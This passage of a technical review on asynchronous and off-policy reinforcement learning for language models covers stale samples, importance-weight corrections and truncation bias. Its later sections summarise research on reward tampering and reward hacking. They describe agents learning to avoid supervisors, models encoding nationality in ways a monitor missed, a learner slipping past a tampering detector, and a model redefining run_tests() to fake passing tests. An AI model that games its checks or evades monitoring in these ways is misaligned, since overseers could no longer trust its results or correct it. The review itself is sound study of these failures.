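| Li, Zhou and Lan | number puzzles, 0.6 billion parameters | sampler rounds its weights to 8 bits | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| Li, Zhou and Lan | same | sampler keeps the initial weights for all 40 updates | 0.2% | 46.5% |
| Li and colleagues | contest mathematics, 8 billion parameters | asynchronous, lag of up to about 8 updates | 36.3% | 41.1% |
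| Li and colleagues | mathematics with code execution, 4 billion parameters | asynchronous | 29.2% | 45.1% |

The number of updates is only a rough measure of the mismatch, because updates vary in size. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) refreshed the sampler every S updates and varied both S and the learning rate η. Whether training stayed stable depended roughly on the product Sη, so doubling the interval required halving the learning rate. By that rule, samples up to 16 updates old at one learning rate are less likely to destabilize training than samples up to 4 updates old at ten times that rate.

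Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate η. Lowering the learning rate can therefore delay collapse without preventing it, and a long stretch of rising reward does not show that a run is stable.

Li, Zhou and Lan explain the collapse as a feedback loop. Lag biases the next update, which moves the learner further from the sampler and so increases the lag. Numerical differences, by contrast, stay about the same size throughout training.

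Staleness does not always reduce accuracy, however. Mroueh and colleagues found that off-policy GRPO matched or clearly beat the on-policy version. Huang and colleagues saw training collapse with samples ten updates old, but their own method stayed stable with samples 128 updates old. With a lag of two updates on a long task that used tools, their method reached the accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. In 2025, *Seer* reported that many practitioners still preferred synchronous training because its rewards were steadier. DeepSeek's report from September 2026 suggests that at least one large developer now accepts some staleness in exchange for speed.

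### What each correction does to a token

The exact importance weight of a long rollout varies too much to use, so practical methods replace it. The table shows the weight that each method gives to each token's gradient in the earlier three-token rollout, which had ratios of 1.10, 1.25 and 0.50 and a positive advantage. Methods that need limits use 0.8 and 1.2.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
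|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight of the rollout | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Token ratios without a cap | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| PPO and GRPO clipping | 1.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| CISPO | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| GSPO | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Masking outside the limits | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

Token ratios correct for the probability of choosing a token given the preceding text, but not for the probability of reaching that text. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* that this omission biases the gradient.

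MiniMax's CISPO caps the importance weight but, unlike PPO's clipping, keeps the token in the update. This preserves more of the learning signal but removes a restraint on how far the policy moves. In runs where Bai and colleagues refreshed the sampler only periodically, both CISPO and an unclipped policy gradient collapsed.

GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the exact weight raised to the power 1/T for a rollout of T tokens. For the earlier thousand-token rollout with an exact weight of about 21,000, the GSPO ratio is 1.01. GSPO then clips the rollout as a unit. Its ratio measures how far the two models differ per token, but it is no longer an importance weight, so it does not restore the average that the learner's own samples would have given.

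Masking discards tokens with unusual ratios. IcePop drops a token when its probabilities under the training program and the inference engine differ too much. M2PO keeps dropping tokens until the average squared weight in the batch falls below a threshold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* masks tokens that are too stale. The model can't learn from the masked tokens, and the most information is lost where the model has changed most.

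### Separating software error from lag

A single ratio can hide a discrepancy between the inference and training software. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.20, the training program gives it 0.25 with the same weights, and the current model gives it 0.22. The total ratio, 0.22/0.20 = 1.10, looks harmless, but it is the product of a software discrepancy of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 and a change in the model of 0.22/0.25 = 0.88.

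In *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the two factors need different limits. A software error is equally bad in either direction, so its limits should be symmetric and strict. PPO's one-sided limit, which depends on the sign of the advantage, should apply to a change in the model. But separating the factors requires the 0.25, and an asynchronous system may already have deleted the version of the model that could compute it. Engineers can store old versions, run a separate model to compute the probabilities, or compute them just before each update. All three take time or memory, so Guan and colleagues also use a moving average of recent models as an approximate reference.

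Results from Li, Zhou and Lan support treating the factors separately. They tested *score centering*, which removes the drift by subtracting the sampler's average gradient at each point. Centering restored the full 46.5% accuracy with the 8-bit sampler but reached only 12.2% with the stale sampler. Adding capped importance weights raised that to 32.0%.

### When a few rollouts outweigh the rest

Another approach is to measure how many samples a weighted batch is really worth. The *effective sample size* of B rollouts with weights $w_i$ is

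$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is B. If one of eight rollouts has a weight of 10 and the others have 0.5 each, it is 13.5²/101.75, or about 1.8. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the effective sample size collapsed before the reward did. Their method multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective share of the batch, relative to its value in on-policy training. In the example, that would reduce the learning rate by about half. This slows learning but does not remove any bias already in the weights.

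Li, Zhou and Lan use the same quantity to detect when importance weighting fails. In their runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size of the lag ratios fell below half the batch. Their method refreshes the sampler at that point.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, arguing that clipping matters much more than importance weighting in GRPO. They derive the group-relative update without assuming anything about where the samples came from, starting from an objective that trades reward against distance from the current model. At the optimum, an equation relates the rewards of any two responses to the changes in their log-probabilities. One gradient step towards satisfying it gives the familiar update, which multiplies the gradient of each response's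 log-probability by that response's reward minus the group mean. On this view, clipping works because it keeps each step small, and they found that the clipping limits could often be much wider than usual.

Despite the derivation, the unclipped, unweighted update can settle on the wrong action when trained on old data, as Yao and colleagues show with a choice among three actions. Suppose the actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0, and a fixed behaviour policy picks them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. Each action's score in the learner's policy changes in proportion to its frequency in the data times the difference between its reward and the average. That gives 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the best action and 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second-best, so the learner ends up choosing the second-best action. Fresh samples would correct this over time, because the learner's own frequencies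 would replace the old ones.

### The continuation comes from an old model too

Weighting a token correctly does not correct for the text that follows it, which the old model wrote. Suppose a model can start a problem with method A or method B, and an old version tried each half the time. The old version succeeded 40% of the time with A and 50% with B, so A has an advantage of −0.05. The current model has become better at A and would succeed 70% of the time with it. It now chooses A 60% of the time, so A's opening token has a ratio of 1.2. The correctly weighted update still pushes A down, because A's advantage was computed from the old model's attempts.

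This is the advantage staleness that Hu and colleagues describe, and they work out how it combines with errors in the weight. If ρ is the exact token ratio, Δ the error in the weight that the learner uses, A the advantage under the current model and e the error in its estimate, the update's error is, up to the gradient factor,

$$\Delta A + \rho\, e + \Delta\, e$$

Because of the last term, the two errors interact. A cap that shrinks the weight also shrinks the damage from a wrong advantage, so tightening both corrections at once can be worse than tightening one. Hu and colleagues found this when they varied both corrections with samples 8, 12 and 16 updates old. Their combined method beat the best asynchronous alternative by 2.0 percentage points on mathematics with tools and by 2.8 on search, and removing the advantage correction lowered the results on both tasks. On search, most of the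 alternatives collapsed late in training.

Zhao and colleagues find the same problem in PPO's value function, or critic, which learns the old model's value rather than the current model's. The gap between the two is largest near the start of a response, because the old model still has the most text left to write. It therefore most affects early choices, such as which method to try.

V-trace, a remedy from older off-policy methods, corrects the value target with a chain of capped importance weights. It does not suit language models, whose reward usually arrives only at the last token. A short chain never reaches the reward, and a long one gives it almost no weight. If each token reduces the weight by 0.5% on average, 0.7% remains after a thousand tokens. Zhao and colleagues correct only the next k tokens and then use the observed return with no further weights. On a hard web-search test, this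 beat the best alternative by 9.8% in relative terms, and training stayed stable with samples 50 updates old.

This compromise applies the correction to a short stretch of text and uses the old model's results uncorrected for the rest. Like the other corrections, it does not account for a supervisor's interruptions.

### Rollouts that end early

Every training system limits the length of a rollout, and the limit acts like a supervisor who stops long answers. Suppose a long method solves a problem 90% of the time when it finishes but exceeds the limit in half its attempts, while a short method always finishes and solves the problem 60% of the time. If unfinished rollouts score zero, the long method averages 0.45 and the model learns the short one. If the system drops unfinished rollouts or lets them finish later, the long method appears to average 0.9.

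Developers may want responses that exceed the length limit to score zero. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes ThinkPrune, which gives no reward past a cutoff and tightens the cutoff each round, so that the model learns to reason in fewer tokens. But *DLER* (2025) found that when the limit fell from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens, the variance of the reward within a prompt rose from 0.29 to 0.40 and GRPO lost accuracy. Normalizing rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group helped restore accuracy.

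In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), half of the training rollouts at the first step hit a 4,096-token limit before finishing, compared with about a third when the limit was 5,120 tokens. The method uses a critic's score as the reward, so an unfinished rollout gets an estimate instead of an automatic zero. With the 4,096-token limit, the average score exceeded the true success rate by only 0.014. With a 1,024-token limit, almost no rollouts finished, the average score was about 0.4 too high, and training failed. The critic's estimate can replace a missing result only while unfinished rollouts resemble those it has learned from.

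In one test by Pronovost and colleagues, an emergency stop ended a simulated agent's episode but brought no penalty. The agents still learned to avoid stops, because a stopped episode gave no further reward, and they did worse at the task as a result. Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat a stop as a truncation.

Some early endings do reflect the model's behaviour. DeepSeek's agents sometimes delete critical files or crash their environment during training, and the system scores such a crash as a failure, with a reward of zero. This is reasonable if the agent caused the crash, but if the hardware failed for unrelated reasons and the system can't tell the difference, the zero penalises whatever the agent was doing.

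### Whether length and difficulty bias follow

When a system drops or cuts short slow rollouts, its training data depends on how the rollouts turned out. Token weights can't correct this selection effect because they account for how likely the model was to write a text but not how likely the text was to reach the learner. Li, Zhou and Lan class the effect as a separate kind of mismatch and recommend forming batches independently of outcomes.

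In DeepSeek's asynchronous training, short rollouts finish first and dominate the early batches, so the company discards some of them and limits how many rollouts from each dataset run at once. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers from one small model were longer on average than right ones. Dropping the longest rollouts would therefore remove more failures than successes and make the model look better than it is, much as discarding interrupted runs does.

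Li and colleagues found that discarding the stalest rollouts biased training towards easy problems. Training reward rose above that of synchronous training, but accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was lower, at 39.2% against 41.1%. In a separate test with a fixed model that used tools, prompts that the model answered less accurately tended to produce staler rollouts, so discarding stale rollouts tends to discard harder problems.

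Their remedy checks how much the model's probabilities for the written text have changed, and makes allowance for old rollouts that the current model would still be likely to write. With this rule, accuracy was 41.3%. In the setting with code execution, even the simple rule did slightly better than synchronous training (45.8% against 45.1%), so the bias does not always do much harm.

*TAILROLL* (2026) ends some of the slowest rollouts early, up to a fixed share per step. With a cap of 5%, generation took 25% less time and the measured reward was maintained. With a cap of 10%, generation took longer than with no early endings, and the reward fell. The paper did not isolate the cause, but the lower reward would be consistent with cutting off long rollouts that were still useful for training. *RollPacker* (2025) keeps long responses by moving them into separate training rounds.

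The loss function can favour length even if every rollout reaches the trainer. *What Broke & Why* compares two ways of averaging the loss. Averaging over all tokens in a batch makes a 1,000-token answer count ten times as much as a 100-token answer, while averaging within each answer first makes them count equally. According to the paper, this one-line difference in code can lead one run to learn to ramble and another to be concise.

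### Resuming under newer weights

A system can pause an unfinished rollout and continue it later instead of scoring it zero or dropping it. *APRIL* (2025) does this with rollouts that are still running when a batch is full. DeepSeek's system can stop generation after any token, switch to the new version of the model, and continue from the saved internal state.

These interruptions are routine, but the reward gives the model no reason to avoid them. A resumed rollout still earns the reward for its answer, so the pause doesn't affect the credit for earlier choices. By contrast, a rollout can't resume if a person stops the agent for good.

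Resuming a paused rollout with a new version of the model adds to the mismatch, since several versions have then written parts of the same rollout. The new version also reuses internal state that an older one computed, so the text after the pause does not come from exactly the model the system has recorded. A learner that stores each token's probability when the token is written can still compute token ratios, but the reward at the end reflects what all the versions wrote.

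### Stale samples are not Q-learning

All these methods estimate how well a recent model did. Even the corrected critics converge to the value of the old model, the current model or something between the two. Unlike Q-learning, none of them takes a maximum over next actions.

Bai and colleagues' method includes a penalty in each token's credit for every later departure from a reference model. It comes closest to Q-learning in one respect, because they prove that its update settles on the same policy whichever mixture of older models wrote the samples, if the samples cover enough possibilities and the model is expressive enough. The method beat GRPO in all seven off-policy comparisons, by up to 2.6 percentage points. But the credit also includes the observed reward, so the learner would still avoid a supervisor who stops its runs.

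Q-learning is hard to apply to language models because each position in the data shows the result of only one token, and a maximum over all tokens tends to pick one that the network has never tried and happens to overrate. This is a bigger problem than the one given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which says that Q-learning fails because computing a maximum over 32,000 to 128,000 possible tokens at every position is intractable. That can't be the whole reason, since a language model already computes a score for every token at every position, and finding the largest takes little extra compute.

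Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) was designed around this problem. Snell and colleagues introduced it in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022). It learns from a fixed dataset of texts and rewards, and estimates both an action value Q for each token and a state value V. Instead of taking a maximum, it fits V to Q with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\, u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\, u^2 & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases} \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

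With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the actions in the data, as in Sarsa. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the data, as in Q-learning. If two actions are equally common and worth 1 and 0, V equals τ. An agent trained this way on the route with a checkpoint would choose the direct route only if τ were above 0.9. A form of Q-learning can therefore be sensitive to interruption or not, depending on τ.

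ILQL generates text using a model of the policy that produced its data, but raises the probability of tokens whose Q exceeds V. An extra loss term keeps the value estimates conservative. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the contents of the dataset still limit such methods.

Several later methods follow the same idea. *Q-SFT* (2024) replaces the separate value outputs with ordinary fine-tuning on weighted examples, so a token's probability serves as its value estimate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates values for whole utterances instead of tokens. VerifierQ trains a model that judges reasoning steps. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies token-level action values to online training from human feedback.

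A method can be called value-based and still have a different target from Q-learning's. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ILQL with a method that fits Q directly to the observed returns. That method also outputs a table-like set of action values, but it doesn't bootstrap, so it learns the value of whatever policy produced the data, including the effects of any interruptions.

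Value-based methods remain a research niche. DeepSeek describes its recipe as standard: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with GRPO-style groups, then distillation, which trains the model to match the token probabilities of stronger teachers. Researchers at Baidu, ByteDance and Meituan also built their 2026 asynchronous methods on PPO or GRPO.

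## Does the distinction matter for reward tampering in theory and in deep reinforcement learning?

In the interruption examples, the agent could avoid a supervisor but could not change the reward calculation. A more capable agent might edit the program that calculates its reward or interfere with the sensors that supply it. *Reward tampering* means changing the mechanism that produces or reports the reward. It is narrower than reward hacking, which also covers exploiting a flaw in the reward function without changing it.

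### A reward function that the agent can change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid with rocks and diamonds as their example. The designers want the agent to push diamonds, and no rocks, into a goal area. Two parameters set the reward at each step:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

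Each parameter is +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid, and stepping on that tile flips the parameter's sign. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start with the wrong signs, so collecting rocks earns reward and collecting diamonds loses it. The agent can tamper by avoiding the user's tile, which prevents the correction, or by stepping on the parameter tiles. An agent that maximizes its observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

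Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from causes to possible effects. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a path leads from one of its actions through that thing to its reward. In the grid, a path runs from the agent's actions through the parameters to later rewards, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper, though the path alone doesn't guarantee one. The diagram describes what the agent maximizes but not how it learns, so the conclusion applies to both on-policy and off-policy learners if they maximize observed reward.

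### Agents that consider or ignore a change of goal

One remedy is to make the agent score the future with the reward function it has now. The usual agent maximizes the first of these sums, and an agent of the new kind, deciding at step k, maximizes the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Flipping a parameter no longer earns anything by itself, because the agent scores the result with the old parameters. But the reward function may still change later, and the agent will then pursue a different goal. The agent's current choice depends on whether it takes that possible change into account.

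Suppose the agent starts with the wrong parameters and can take one of two routes before bringing in either two rocks or one diamond. On the short route, it passes the user, who corrects its parameters. It then brings in the diamond, which the old parameters score at −1. The detour avoids the user but reduces the total reward by 0.1 because it takes extra steps. The agent keeps its old parameters and brings in the rocks, for a total of 1.9. An agent that foresees how the correction will change its behavior takes the detour. An agent that assumes it will still bring in the rocks values the short route at 2 and takes it, so it ends up bringing in the diamond.

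Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent TI-considering and the second TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency to abandon earlier plans. In their grid, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user or change the parameters, and gathers diamonds. The TI-considering agent is preferable if the main danger is accidental damage to a correct reward function, while the TI-ignoring agent is preferable if people may need to change that function.

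These results depend on assumptions. For example, the reward function must not affect the world directly, because otherwise an agent might change its own goal to convince others that it will cooperate. For the considering agent, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next.

### What this says about Sarsa and Q-learning

The two values for the short route, −1 and 2, correspond to the next actions that Sarsa and Q-learning use in their updates. Sarsa uses fetching the diamond, which the agent goes on to do, and Q-learning uses fetching the rocks, which the agent currently values most. Citing the work on interruptions, Everitt and colleagues suggest in one sentence, without a proof or an experiment, that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and off-policy agents such as Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. Safe Sarsa is a likely exception among the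 variants of Sarsa, because it should behave like Q-learning here, as it does under interruption.

This suggestion, about whether an agent preserves its reward function, applies only if the learner scores the future with its current reward function. Ordinary Sarsa and Q-learning don't do that. Both compute their targets from r, the reward the agent just observed. If flipping a parameter makes rocks give more reward, r is higher in both algorithms, and both raise the value of stepping onto the tile. PPO and GRPO also learn from observed rewards. If honest attempts at a task earn an average reward of 0.6 and attempts that alter the checker earn 1, both algorithms make altering the checker more likely.

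Experiments with neural networks support this for both classes of algorithm. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested DDQN, a form of Q-learning, and TD3, which suits continuous movements. Both are off-policy algorithms that learn from stored data. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, and DDQN learned to exploit it. DDQN also exploited the flaws in three other gridworlds, and TD3 did so in three simulated robot tasks, including one where a hidden button gave a bonus of 50.

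The on-policy example is PPO in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that PPO ended with a hacking rate of 91.5% in the data released with *MONA*. The on-policy and off-policy environments are too different to show which class tampers more, but neither class is safe from reward tampering.

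Opryshko and colleagues also built a practical version of an agent that protects its current goal. When an observed reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicts, the method briefly trains one copy of the agent with the new data and another without it. It then scores both policies using the agent's current estimates, and accepts the data only if they don't lower the score. If those estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the method rejects any data that would reduce the true return by more than 2ε. Across the seven tasks, its performance was close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

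The method needs some initial data without tampering, so that the agent learns what normal rewards look like. In one gridworld, it worked in every run after 300 steps of such training, but without that training it did no better than plain DDQN. According to the paper, a poor start can entrench bad preferences. The rocks-and-diamonds agent that walks around the user has the same weakness. The method would probably also reject data from a genuine correction if that data lowered its score.

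### Learning the goal and trusting the sensors

Everitt and colleagues also consider two designs in which the agent has to learn the reward function. In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximize the reward function that the user intends and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. This gives it a reason to visit the user, provided it knows the corrections are trustworthy. But the designers have to specify how the evidence relates to the user's intentions, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore valid corrections. The second design uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Both designs give the agent an incentive to gather information, possibly by unwelcome means such as interrogating the user.

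An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped pictures to its camera lens. One solution is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has learned to predict future observations has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function can read those beliefs correctly.

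These solutions change what the agent maximizes, and some are expensive to compute. A simpler approach changes which action receives the feedback.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses *approval* as feedback, which is a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The learner can therefore be *myopic*, setting the discount factor γ to 0 and considering only the feedback for the present step. The targets of Q-learning and Sarsa are then identical, because the term for the next action disappears.

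Myopia removes the incentive to prepare for tampering later, but an action that tampers immediately still pays. If pressing a button adds 10 to the feedback, the learner credits the press with the extra 10. Decoupled approval prevents this by sampling twice from the same policy. The agent carries out one action, a, and asks the supervisor about another, the *query* k. The learner then updates only the probability of the query:

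$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s), \qquad \tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

Here δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of the query, and $c_{s'}$ is the amount that tampering adds to the feedback. This amount depends on the next state s′, and so on the executed action, but not on the query. Because the agent samples a and k independently, the average update splits in two:

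$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde d\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]$$

The last factor is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. Only the true approval remains, however large the corruption. If a and k are the same action, the expectation doesn't split and the corruption stays in the update.

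The derivation assumes that tampering raises the feedback for all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise the feedback specifically for queries about those same actions.

### Testing it in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a three-dimensional simulation where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10, and collecting it ends the episode. The simulation stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

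| Algorithm | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner, maximizing long-term reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning from approval, not decoupled | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled, no importance correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Q-learning, decoupled, with importance correction | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
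| *Learner whose reward is out of reach, for comparison* | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its result serves as a benchmark. The decoupled policy gradient tampered no more often than that agent. The figures are averages of two runs per algorithm. Repeated runs differed by less than 3 percentage points, except for the standard learner, whose runs differed by 20.

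The standard learner, a form of Q-learning that reuses old data, tampered even though it was off-policy. The experiment didn't include a policy-gradient learner that maximized long-term reward, so we can't tell whether the on-policy counterpart would have done better or worse. Within Q-learning, replacing long-term reward with myopic approval produced the largest reduction in tampering, from 78% to 26%. Approval agents that weren't decoupled tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks.

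Penalizing detected tampering worked badly. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. A learner penalized using this detector still tampered in 84% of episodes. It moved the blocks a little at a time and evaded the detector in 46% of episodes.

### The same feedback with a different weighting

The importance correction in the Q-learning rows divides each update by the probability that the agent queries that action, so rare queries count for more. Without it, Q-learning can prefer tampering even though the query never causes the corruption.

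For example, suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for an honest action and 0 for a tampering one, and taking the tampering action adds 10 to the feedback. Training has two equally long phases. The agent picks tampering 95% of the time in one phase and 5% of the time in the other, for both actions and queries.

| | Average feedback for honest queries | Average feedback for tampering queries |
|---|---|---|
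| Mostly tampering phase | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Mostly honest phase | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both phases, each query counted once | 1.95 | 9.05 |
| Both phases, with importance correction | 6 | 5 |

Within each phase, honesty gets feedback 1 higher than tampering. But most of the tampering queries come from the phase with inflated feedback, so tampering looks far better in the plain average. The importance correction gives both phases equal weight and recovers the true difference.

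Uesato and colleagues ran this two-action problem 100 times per algorithm from random starting values. Q-learning strongly favoured the honest action in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without the correction, and none without decoupling. The first two algorithms received feedback from the same function and differed only in how they weighted it. Knowing the reward is therefore not enough to predict what an algorithm will learn to do.

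### What fresh samples contribute

Policy gradients do not need this correction if the queries come from the current policy. In the same two-action problem, the decoupled policy gradient favoured the honest action in 95% of runs. Stale queries cause the same drift as other stale samples, and the corruption term then returns.

Suppose an older version of the agent chose tampering half the time, for both actions and queries, and the current version chooses it 40% of the time. The corruption averages 5. If one parameter controls the choice, as in the earlier example with two routes, the corruption pushes the parameter towards tampering by 5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.5. The approval pushes it the other way by only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the agent moves back towards tampering.

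Subtracting the batch's average feedback solves this case and leaves a push of 0.25 towards honesty. GRPO's group mean would do the same. But a single average is not enough if a batch mixes data from several versions of the agent, for the same reason as in the table. With equal amounts of data from the two phases and a current policy that picks each action half the time, the corruption pushes towards tampering by about 2.0, while the approval pushes towards honesty by only 0.25. Importance weights on the queries remove the corruption term in both cases, but clipping those weights brings some of it back.

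On-policy sampling therefore helps decoupled approval by making the cancellation exact without importance weights. It does not help a learner that gets feedback on the action it carries out. In the two-action problem, the policy gradient without decoupling never learned to prefer honesty, even though its samples were on-policy.

### Myopic training of language models

Farquhar and colleagues applied myopic approval to language models. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), rewards each step with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. It doesn't credit a step with the rewards from later steps. A MONA agent can therefore gain only by influencing the present state and reward, whereas an ordinary agent can also gain by influencing any later ones. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present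 step.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and was then rewarded for writing code that passed them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

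In the other language test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. Nationality always predicted the right answer in the artificial data, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality in ways the monitor missed, while the model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

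Both methods received the same rewards for each step, but they differed in how far back the learner passed each reward. The coding runs used a small buffer of eight stored rollouts, so their data may not have been strictly on-policy.

MONA requires the overseer to judge a step without seeing what happens next, rather than sampling a separate query. Farquhar and colleagues tested dropping this rule by having a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and using the resulting score as approval. The model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed these cues. Although the decisions came from a different policy, they still depended on the summary that the approval was supposed to judge.

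A good approval signal is hard to build. In Camera Dropbox, perfect approval produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time with no hacking. When Heath replaced it with approval from learned classifiers, the best run showed no hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it.

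MONA also can't stop a hack that takes only one step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may reduce performance and because people can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

### When the text affects its own score

Decoupled approval could work for a language model when tampering affects all evaluations equally. The system would sample two continuations, run one and ask a supervisor about the other. If the one it ran edited a scoring script that all evaluations share, every score would rise by the same amount and the effect would cancel out.

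In ordinary training, however, the system scores the same rollout that it runs. A rollout that alters its own tests usually raises only its own score, so the corruption depends on the action being scored. In the two-action problem, if tampering adds 10 only to feedback about tampering, the learner receives 10 for tampering and 1 for honesty. It then learns to tamper even if every sample is fresh.

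Separating the executed text from the judged text doesn't help if the judged text influences the supervisor. A persuasive but wrong answer raises its own score when the supervisor reads it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may still work if such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show a subtler version of the problem in training from human preferences, where the reward model is trained on the language model's own answers. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its good answers mentioned "AI" and its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers, and the best and worst for each prompt became a training pair. Given similar answers with and without "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it in 79.4% of cases. But the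 good answers usually contained the word, so the reward model trained on these rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of similar pairs.

Training then raised the share of answers that mention "AI" from 19% to almost 100%. The outcome was the same with PPO, which samples new answers as it trains, and with direct preference optimization, which learns from the stored pairs. Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the word into the model on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise by themselves. When they made answers with and without the word about equally good, choosing the highest-scoring of several samples no longer favoured the word. Repeating the process with new preference data from the updated model did not solve the problem without making the answers worse.

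## Does it matter for reward hacking where the training samples come from?

A policy-gradient update makes every token of a high-scoring hack more likely, whether the current model or an older one wrote it. The source of the samples can still matter because it affects how often hacks appear in the data, whether honest answers appear beside them, and which prompt the model learns to associate with them. Hacking learned on one task can also spread to others. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) reported that language models trained on simple hacks went on to more complex ones, including reward tampering.

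### Hacks in the model's own samples

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed the tests earned another 3. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real tests, and even an empty function earned full marks. No prompt or earlier fine-tuning encouraged the model to do this. The researchers used GRPO on fresh samples, with 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems per step. In all ten runs, hacks came to outnumber correct answers.

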